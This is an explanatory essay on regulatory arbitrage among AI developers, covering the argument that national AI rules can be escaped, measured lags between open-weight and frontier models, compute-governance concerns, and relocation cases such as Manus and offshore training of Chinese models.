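# Regulatory arbitrage and the race to the bottom among AI developers across jurisdictions

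## What is the argument that national AI rules can be escaped?

Most law on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from single countries or, in the European Union's case, a single bloc. AI companies and their software are less tied to one territory. Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to base a firm, or where to build or release a product, so that a weaker rule applies. Tshilidzi Marwala (2026), in the United Nations University article *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. The argument against relying on national law is that AI developers can do much the same, that this freedom puts pressure on careful companies and strict governments, and that only internationally coordinated rules could hold developers to a standard.

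### The gradual picture

The argument responds to the view that a government can regulate AI alone, without a binding treaty, if AI improves step by step over years or decades. On this view, the government would have time to watch what happens, write a rule, and fix the rule if it works badly.

A well-known source of the view that AI's effects will be gradual is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades because companies must first build products around a new capability and people must change how they work. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so regulators are right to focus on use and leave development mostly alone, apart from requirements such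 as transparency.

They acknowledge that companies sometimes compete by cutting safety, and list American examples from garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Firms in those industries could push the costs of accidents onto workers and customers, and the race to cut safety stopped once regulation made the firms bear those costs. They think Cruise fell behind Waymo, its more cautious rival in self-driving cars, in large part because it lost its licence.

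Narayanan and Kapoor are even more optimistic about countries. They see "no straightforward reason" to expect a race between states, because accidents mostly hurt people where a system is used, so a lax government harms its own citizens. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off the kind of race that nuclear weapons did.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that national rules are enough. A reader might infer from their account that gradual progress makes treaties unnecessary, but that is not their position. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they set aside cyberattacks on foreign countries when they discuss competition between states. They grant that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home so that its industry wins abroad. They also write that international cooperation must play an important role. But they reject nonproliferation, meaning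 policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, partly because it would take unprecedented international coordination.

### The reply in five steps

The reply accepts gradual progress and draws the opposite lesson from it.

1. Slow progress gives followers time to catch up, so many firms in many countries come to hold the same capability.
2. A developer that dislikes one country's rules can move to another country.
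3. Anyone can carry an openly released model across a border, and nobody can call it back.
4. Developers and governments with low standards take business from those with high standards, who then lower theirs.
5. Therefore only internationally coordinated rules can bind developers.

The argument's steps, up to and including the undercutting, are empirical claims that evidence can support or weaken. The conclusion about coordinated rules is an inference from those claims, and it might not follow even if they are all true.

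The argument starts from slow, multipolar progress, in which AI advances gradually and several states and firms stay close to the leader. If one developer in one country were far ahead of everyone else, that country's law would be enough to regulate it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, as GPT-4 was in 2023. Building one takes a great deal of training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and at first only a few rich developers can afford it.

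The price then falls as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given level of capability requires. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed result has dropped by a factor of three or more each year. At a factor of three, a model that takes 900 units of compute today would take 100 in two years. The report estimates that hardware and algorithms together cut the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion now would cost at most about $250,000 in six years.

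*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also predicts that capabilities available at first to only a few well-resourced developers will slowly reach those with less compute. According to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), small, cheap projects are harder for regulators to see and to enforce rules against.

The lag is the time between a leading model reaching some level of capability and a follower or open-weight model reaching it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the lag of the best openly available models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. The two camps hardly differ on this point. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, write that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. They recommend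 resilience, which means strengthening society's defences.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that private AI companies "can generally relocate easily", so national regulation could lead to competition between regulators. A firm only has to move whatever the rule applies to, which might be its legal seat, its researchers, its data centres or the place where it launches a product. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) applies the argument to companies that rent out computing power. If one country alone imposed oversight on them, even one with as large a share of that business as the United States, providers and customers might move to places with lighter rules, and the riskiest projects would have the most reason to go.

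Arbitrage can also happen on a small scale. Under the EU's AI Act, member states set up regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies try out AI systems. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some developers will choose whichever national sandbox looks least strict. They would be taking advantage of differences in how officials apply the law, even though the law is the same in every member state.

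Open release can let a model escape national rules without its developer relocating. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one, R1, in January 2025. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting sites can take such a model down, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines and other sites survive. Users can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests, and the developer can't make them install a fix. A government that wanted to impose a condition on R1 after its release would have had to deal with every holder of a copy.

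### Two races to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, each party lowers its standards because others have lowered theirs. The argument involves one race among developers and another among governments, and people often treat them as the same race.

An AI developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and so test less next time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a collective action problem in which most people in the field might prefer a low-risk approach, but one organisation that takes more risk raises the pressure on all the others to do the same.

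Governments compete with each other over rules. If a country drops its testing requirement because its neighbour has none and it fears losing a laboratory, that is a race to the bottom even if every company involved would have run the tests willingly. Bengio and colleagues, who discuss this competition separately from the one between firms, say that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI capabilities and adopting safety measures that could slow development, particularly if they believe other countries aren't adopting comparable ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports one such delay, in which the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE-Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment.

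When all the competing developers fall under one government, that government can end the race between them with an ordinary law, as in the meatpacking and steamboat cases. A race among developers therefore doesn't by itself show that a treaty is needed. The case for a treaty depends on either a race among governments, which would stop them from passing such a law, or foreign rivals beyond the law's reach who take customers from the firms that obey it.

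### Rules on building and rules on selling

"Moving away from a rule" also covers two situations, depending on the type of rule. A development rule applies to any model built in a territory, such as a law requiring a licence for training runs above a certain size. A market rule, such as a law requiring safety tests for every chatbot offered to residents, applies to any model sold or used in the territory, wherever its developer built it.

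A company that moves abroad escapes only the development rule. If it moves its laboratory to avoid the testing law, it still has to test unless it gives up the country's customers. How much a market rule can achieve therefore depends on how much the market is worth. If the market is large enough, firms may find it cheaper to build one compliant product and sell it everywhere. When EU rules spread this way, it is called the Brussels effect. For example, a developer might write its safety documentation to the EU's standard and then use it for all its customers.

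Most countries have few AI developers for a development rule to bind. Bengio and colleagues reproduce figures showing that 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. A government elsewhere that worries about frontier models is mainly choosing among market rules, so the threat that developers will leave matters less there than in the United States or China.

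Market rules also have gaps. A free download may have no seller for a regulator to fine. Market rules govern what people inside the country buy and use, but the harm may come from a criminal abroad using a model that was never sold in the victim's country. The belief that accidents stay mostly local is more plausible for a faulty medical system than for a tool that helps people break into computers.

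### From "harder" to "only"

Few people who make the argument state its conclusion at full strength. *Governing Through the Cloud* comes fairly close, saying that the greatest possible consistency between countries will be "key" to oversight that resists evasion. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which concerns markets of interacting AI agents, makes the milder claim that international agreements and harmonised rules "may play an important role" and should leave no safe havens for misaligned agents.

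The most widely reviewed statement of the argument is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Over 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues define regulatory arbitrage a little more narrowly than above, as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. They write that it is "harder" for countries to address this without strong international coordination, which is a much weaker claim than that it is impossible. They list it beside harms that cross borders, unequal capacity to govern and incompatible national standards. They also give the drawbacks of coordination: less sovereignty, less experimentation with different rules, long negotiations, and less room to fit a rule to local conditions. They leave open whether and where coordination is required, and they make no policy recommendations.

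Marwala sets out more steps of the argument than anyone else here. He argues that developers who find safety audits too burdensome "might move development" elsewhere, that avoiding safety rules can become a competitive edge, and that the world risks a regulatory race to the bottom. He offers no data and names no company that has moved. He thinks a global regulator is unlikely and doesn't ask for one. He wants countries to recognise each other's core safety standards and to align their laws with international technical standards. He also wants developers to keep auditable records of how they train and test their models as a condition of market access. A large country could impose that condition on its own, which is in tension with the idea that national rules can't hold.

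People who want less regulation also use these premises. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a critique of that position, reports a warning from OpenAI that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and that even modest compliance requirements could harm national security. If developers can leave, a government may conclude that it should either coordinate with other governments or keep its own rules light. A developer that issues this warning also has an obvious interest in convincing governments of it.

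The step to "only coordinated rules" faces a further difficulty. If developers can escape one country's rules by moving to a second, they can escape an agreement among fifty countries by moving to a fifty-first that declines to sign and invites them in. The easier it is to move, the weaker the case for both national rules and any incomplete agreement. Someone who defends the conclusion has to explain why holdouts, the states or firms that stay outside an agreement and can undercut it, would be few, weak or easy to shut out. They also have to explain why a large market, a developer's home state or control over the supply of advanced chips couldn't constrain developers without a treaty.

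### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress spreads capability | The lag stays short in slower periods, and more countries host developers near the frontier | The lag grows, or the group near the frontier shrinks |
| Developers can move | A frontier developer relocates after a rule takes effect, and the rule no longer reaches it | Developers threaten to leave and stay, or their home state stops them |
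| Released weights defeat national rules | People in a strict country readily run models that its law forbids | Safeguards survive tampering, or businesses avoid the forbidden models |
| Lax developers undercut careful ones | A developer drops a safety practice because a rival has none | Careful developers keep or gain customers |
| Lax governments undercut strict ones | A government weakens a rule to keep or attract developers | Governments go on adopting rules that their rivals lack |
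| Only coordinated rules bind | Developers evade national rules and obey joint ones, despite holdouts | One country or bloc gets foreign developers to comply on its own |

Motive is hard to establish in most of these tests. Companies move for tax, staff and investors as well as for lighter regulation, and governments also weaken laws for reasons unrelated to foreign competition, so timing alone proves little. If few developers relocate, it could mean that they are less mobile than the argument assumes, or that governments gave in before developers had to move.

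## Does slower progress spread AI capability to more states and firms?

The first step of the argument is that slow progress lets followers catch up with the leader. Whether they do depends on why progress is slow, since some causes slow only the leader and others slow its followers more.

### The leader's speed and the follower's lag

The gap in capability between a leader and a follower is roughly the leader's speed multiplied by the follower's lag. If the leader gains 12 points a year on some scale of capability, a follower four months behind trails by 4 points. If the leader slows to 3 points a year and the follower stays four months behind, it trails by only 1 point. More firms are then close to the frontier, although none has shortened its lag.

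This only works if the lag stays the same when the leader slows down. It might stay the same for a follower that mostly copies the leader by reading published research, hiring the leader's former employees, or using distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Copying an advance probably takes about as long whether the leader needed six months or two years to make it.

The lag also needn't grow if the leader's own government slows it, for example by requiring a year of testing that doesn't apply abroad, because foreign followers keep their old pace and narrow the gap. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that a state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, and his paper is about events that could leave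 governments unable to restrain it.

If progress slows because each advance takes more compute, followers take longer to catch up. The leader may need years to raise the money and build the data centres for its next model, but a follower with a small budget must increase its compute by a larger multiple to match it. If the leader's speed halves and the lag doubles, the gap in capability stays the same, and no new firm has reached the frontier.

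If progress slows because new ideas are scarce, the effect on the spread of AI capability is harder to predict. Other developers can catch up when the leader stalls, but the scarcity also slows the discovery of cheaper methods, which poorer developers depend on.

### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

A poorer developer can reach the leader's present level without matching its spending if it waits for algorithms to improve. Let *k* be the leader's training compute divided by the most the follower can afford, and let *a* be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. After *t* years the requirement has fallen by a factor of *a*ᵗ, so the follower can build the model once *a*ᵗ = *k*. That gives

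*t* = log *k* / log *a*.

Barnett cites estimates of *a* ranging from 3 to 60. The table gives the wait in years for those two rates and one in between.

| Leader's compute ÷ follower's compute | 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The middle row covers a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and a developer that can afford 10²⁴. Several developers can already afford 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released in December 2025. The sixfold column also applies to a developer whose algorithms improve threefold and whose computing budget doubles each year.

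The formula does not include the leader's speed. Once somebody has reached a capability, the compute needed to reach it falls at the same rate whether the leader keeps advancing or stops. Slower progress therefore doesn't spread a given capability any faster, but it does leave the leader with a smaller advantage when others catch up to that capability. For a government worried about one particular capability, such as help with building a weapon, the date when others get it matters much more than how far the leader has moved on by then.

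A slowdown can also lengthen the follower's wait. If the next advance takes 10²⁷ FLOP and the follower can still use only 10²⁴, the wait at the threefold rate rises from 4.2 years to 6.3. If better algorithms become rare and *a* drops to 1.5, even the hundredfold gap takes more than eleven years to close.

The formula assumes that followers get the better algorithms. A leader that keeps its methods secret denies everyone else the savings, at least for a while. The leader can also spend its own savings on a larger model, so cheaper training lets more developers reach a past year's level of capability without necessarily bringing them closer to the current frontier.

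Followers have sometimes caught up much faster than these numbers imply. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same in January 2026 as xAI's Grok 4 had in July 2025, with roughly 1/86 of the estimated training compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixtyfold a year, they would take thirteen months to make up that difference, but Moonshot took less than seven. Epoch marks the compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Distillation could also explain part of Moonshot's speed.

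China also lags the United States by less than the gap in computing power would imply. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's and the Chinese lag at about six and a half months. Algorithmic progress would take two and a half years to close a 16-fold gap at the threefold annual rate, and eight months at the sixtyfold rate. National totals are a poor guide to any single training run, since American companies divide their chips among several developers and use many of them to serve customers. Still, the comparison suggests that something besides general algorithmic progress helps followers catch up.

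### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier Epoch AI comparison, the gap was three months and about 7 points.

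The 8 points are more than the index usually gains in four months, probably because closed models advance in jumps and overshoot the level that an open model later reaches. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which overlaps GPT-5.5's range of 155 to 166. An estimated lag of five months for one model could easily be off by several months.

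The choice of tests matters at least as much. In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models. By DeepSeek's own results, the lag was about two months.

CAISI estimates an ability θᵢ for each model *i* and a difficulty δⱼ for each task *j*. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some it had never published, and chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore more than twelve times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

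The two models scored nearly the same on published mathematics contests, but on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to tests they know, so lags measured on well-known benchmarks probably understate how far behind the followers are. CAISI's figure seems the safer guide to how this model would perform on an unfamiliar task, although it concerns one model from one developer.

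Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at a narrower skill, breaking into computers. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) finds that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from what a technically minded beginner could do to what would take an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

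The longer lag comes from a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and the simulated networks have no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It warns against drawing conclusions about any skill other than hacking.

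In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry applies a cyber version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, a later model from the same company, and estimates a lag at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models also lagged by about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of each open model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open model and was 93 days behind. The lag grows each day until somebody releases a better open model, so figures taken at release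 are the lowest. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the lag between laboratories is longer than the lag between products.

These figures measure how old past capabilities were when followers reached them, and the next one may take longer to reach. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing on a target, while the leading models succeeded about 20 times. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain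 the weakness.

But Kimi K3 did finish the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Before it, only four publicly released models had done so, all of them closed. A developer can be far behind the leaders on average and still reach a capability threshold that matters to regulators.

### More firms, mostly in two countries

The group of developers near the frontier has grown to include more Chinese companies. In its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported that an increasing number of Chinese companies were building models at the level of China's best and of the world's best open-weight models. A government might have watched one or two Chinese developers in 2024, but by late 2026 it would have had to watch at least Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

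The evidence that slower progress spreads capability to more states is much weaker. Every leading model in the measurements above, open or closed, came from a company in the United States or China. American companies also publish weights, and the best American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier. A wider choice of Chinese and American developers makes each government's job harder, but it falls short of the world of many capable states that the argument describes.

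The use of AI has spread far more widely than the ability to build it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) to train, while a cluster of a few GPUs can run it. Running a model can be very cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

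Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for signs of which models researchers had used. In 2026, 44% of articles that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of that use, and use of the main Western open families fell from 2025 to 2026. Thousands of research groups in many countries therefore depend on a few developers. If those developers stopped releasing weights, most groups couldn't build a replacement, though they would keep the models they already had.

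A government has to deal with far more parties to regulate the use of finished models than to regulate training, because few companies train models and an enormous number of people use them. Slow progress at the frontier has little effect on the number of users.

### Which losses of control governments could reverse

Barnett considers the same spread from the perspective of a government that may one day want to stop dangerous training runs. He imagines a regime that bans training above a set amount of compute and gathers large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose this option and rates how hard each would be to undo, giving different ratings to the spread of hardware and the improvement of algorithms.

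Smuggled chips are hard to track because they leave no sales records. Governments might also stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Chip production could spread to new factories in more countries. Barnett rates losing track of chips, whether existing or new, as difficult to reverse but not hopeless. Chips are physical objects, and a determined government could find and move many of them, though doing so would be very difficult politically.

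He worries more about the number of untracked chips than about their share of the total. Suppose the world had 20 million AI chips and 99% of them sat in known data centres. The remaining 1% would be 200,000 chips, twice his larger figure for a frontier training run. In this invented example, most of the world's hardware could be easy to monitor while a forbidden project still had enough chips.

Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. Depending on the estimate, a government that set its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to lower it to 10²⁴ within one to four years to keep out models of the same capability. The lower limit would cover many more harmless projects, and the government would have to monitor many smaller clusters. If a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks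 control through compute would probably be infeasible.

The spread of hardware and better algorithms each make the other a bigger problem. A hidden cluster that is too small to train a frontier model this year may be large enough in three years as algorithms improve. Better methods of distributed training, which links chips at separate sites into one training run, could let a developer combine several clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. A regime could limit research into such methods, but Barnett expects this to be hard to enforce, partly because researchers could move to states that don't cooperate.

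The paper includes little evidence about how close any of this is, and Barnett admits that nobody knows how much spread would be too much. He also focuses on preventing a catastrophe, which requires near-complete coverage, but many ordinary rules can tolerate some evasion. For example, a safety test for commercial chatbots still protects most customers if a few hobbyists train their own.

### Chips, data centres and money

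AI's physical infrastructure is currently among the most concentrated parts of the world economy. According to Barnett, a small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. They rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips, and for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. New ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. Most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, and the majority are in the United States, although the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

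Revenue has spread even less than computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, partly because most of them give their best models away. If each frontier advance costs several times more than the last, those companies will have trouble funding the next one from sales.

The chip shortage has already affected Chinese developers. In late 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had delayed releases because it could get less time on advanced chips. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rented such chips to Chinese companies. American developers were also making distillation harder, for example by hiding their models' intermediate reasoning, though several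 Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. The article suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months, from between three and six.

That forecast rests on press reports rather than a published calculation, and Raschka's December figure of 93 days hardly fits it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had also changed its tests in ways that lowered Chinese scores, as Tom's Hardware acknowledges. The forecast's direction is still plausible. When followers rent the leader's chips and learn from the leader's models, the leader's country can partly control how far behind they are. If progress slowed while chips became harder to get and distillation harder to do, the number of developers near the frontier could shrink.

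### Progress since 2024 has been fast

The argument assumes slow progress, but measured progress in AI has recently been fast. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 in February 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. Scores rose by about 8 points a year over the first interval and 15 over the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models went from completing under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to more than 40%.

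These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about economic effects that benchmarks don't measure. But slow adoption does little to support the first step of the argument. The number of developers who can build a dangerous model depends on what models can do and what they cost to train, not on whether offices have learned to use them.

Followers have also kept up without a slowdown. The gap between open and closed models narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, according to outside data in AISI's trends report. AISI also measured a shrinking lag in hacking ability during a period of rapid advances at the frontier. Much of the argument would therefore probably still hold without slower progress, as long as the lag stays short.

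When the leader is progressing quickly, a lag of a few months can separate a model that usually completes a simulated network attack from one that completes it once in ten tries. AISI describes this interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems. The leader's home government can also use it to require tests or delay a release, but most legislatures take longer than a few months to pass a law.

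## Can an AI developer escape a country's rules by moving?

The argument's second step is that developers can move away from rules they dislike. A developer's legal seat, headquarters, staff, data centres and customers can all be in different countries, so moving each one escapes different rules and has different drawbacks.

| What moves | Rules it can escape | Rules that still apply | Main cost |
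|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Company law, some tax and investment rules | Rules on work, hardware or sales in the old country | Lawyers and a shareholder vote |
| Headquarters | Rules for companies run from the country | Market rules, and often the home state's controls on technology | Disruption, and perhaps the home state's permission |
| Research staff | Rules on research done in the country | Market rules, export controls on know-how | Visas, pay, and people who won't go |
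| Training compute | Rules on training runs in the country, limits on land and power | Rules on the company itself, market rules | New or rented data centres, licences for chips |
| Customers | Market rules | Development rules | The revenue |

A company that re-registers in Singapore but keeps its researchers in San Francisco still has to obey California's rules on the work they do there. A developer can give up customers by withdrawing a product, without relocating anybody.

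### When moving pays

A firm gains by moving when

*S* > *C* + *L*,

where *S* is what it saves by no longer complying, *C* is the cost of the move, and *L* is the profit from any market it loses.

Suppose a country requires safety tests that cost a developer $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years. If the rule applies only to models built in the country and relocation costs $400 million, the developer can move, keep selling there, and save $600 million over that period. If the same tests are a condition of sale, moving saves nothing unless the developer also stops selling there. If that would mean losing $3 billion in profit, the developer will stay and run the tests.

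The saving also depends on whether the old rule stops applying. In this invented example, a 70% chance that the home government enforces the rule abroad would cut the expected saving from $1 billion to $300 million, and the move would no longer pay.

Delay can hurt a developer more than the tests themselves. A six-month wait like Baidu's is at least as long as most estimates of the lag, so a leader could lose most of its advantage. But relocating a laboratory also takes time, so moving makes more sense for a firm that expects repeated delays than for one with a single model waiting for approval.

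### Manus

The best-documented relocation of an AI company is the move by Manus, a Chinese start-up that became known in 2025 for an AI agent, a program that needs little supervision to carry out tasks such as building a website. The American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million in Manus. The United States restricts investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury asked questions about the deal. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) says that Manus moved to Singapore almost immediately afterwards, in the summer of 2025, and that Beijing had reportedly approved the move.

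Manus moved far more than its registration. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, cites reports that the company shifted its operations to Singapore, cut its team in China to core technical staff, and stopped serving Chinese users. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company, for about $2 billion according to Reuters.

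On 27 April 2026 China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that a security review had prohibited the foreign investment, and ordered the companies to undo the sale. By then Manus had been based in Singapore for most of a year. Meta didn't publicly contest the order, and by early May it was reportedly preparing to undo the purchase. On 11 August Manus told some users to back up their data because it was separating from Meta. It formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, with its founders in charge, as TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported.

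Beijing had two obvious sources of pressure that didn't depend on where Manus was registered. Semafor reports that China barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country during the inquiry, and that Meta earns billions of dollars a year in advertising revenue from China. Singapore showed no interest in protecting the company. In July one of its ministers, Chee Hong Tat, said that a technology company's home country decides whether it may leave for Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

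Manus changed countries within months because American investment rules hindered its funding, and China intervened to keep an American company from getting technology. None of these accounts mentions an AI safety rule, so the case is weak evidence that AI companies move to escape such rules. It does show that a determined home state can still intervene after a company has left.

That lesson may not extend to other cases. In The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups*, Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong calls Manus "an extreme outlier" because it tried so hard to erase its Chinese origins. Beijing also seems to have tolerated the company's move but objected to its sale. A small country with no leverage over the buyer couldn't count on the same result, nor could a country whose courts would reject a travel ban on founders.

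### Founders who leave earlier

After the Manus order, China told AI companies to seek permission before raising Western money and banned exports of AI technologies, including frontier models and source code, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. In response, several companies that wanted to list their shares in China moved their holding companies to the mainland from places such as the Cayman Islands, presumably to win official approval. Semafor cites a report that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was considering unwinding its overseas holding structure.

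Other founders are still going to Singapore, but more discreetly. Hindustan Times describes "hybrid" companies whose founders include both Chinese citizens and foreigners, and newcomers who arrive with little more than an idea and give up Chinese subsidies to start abroad. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI firms in Singapore, told The Straits Times that he expected founders to leave earlier than planned, because a company that first incorporates in China may never be able to leave.

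Counting relocations can miss some of the effects of a country's rules. A founder who registers a first company in Singapore because of Chinese rules hasn't moved a company, so the choice won't appear in any list of relocations. Such a list would also miss the effect of a safety rule that discouraged people from founding AI companies.

The founders' main reason for leaving seems to be money. One Singapore-registered company, which makes software that reads text in images, has contractors in Chengdu, China, do most of its engineering. Its bosses think it would be worth ten to fifteen times as much in America as in China. If a company is worth $50 million in China and $500 million in America, the $450 million difference would pay for a lot of safety testing. Founders also complain of price wars in China, poor access to American models, and travel restrictions that reportedly now extend to AI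 researchers' relatives.

This evidence consists of interviews and examples, with no count of how many founders have left, and the figures for new offices in Singapore suggest a different pattern. More than 40 AI companies opened or announced an office there in 2026, but almost half were American, about a fifth were European, and a much smaller share were Chinese, according to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral are both on the list, but they opened branches to win customers in Asia and have not left their home countries.

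### Training abroad to get around chip controls

An AI developer can move its computing abroad more easily than it can move the company. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but for years a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a third country. By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, according to a longer extract in OODA Loop under the same title. A data-centre operator in Singapore called the arrangement "all legally compliant".

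This is a very pure case of regulatory arbitrage, because the headquarters, staff and customers could all stay in China while the training went to a place where the export rule did not apply. In the test's terms, *C* was little more than the rent and *L* was zero.

A foreign subsidiary can also be enough to get around a restriction on the parent company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that OpenAI and Google confirmed they supply advanced models to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

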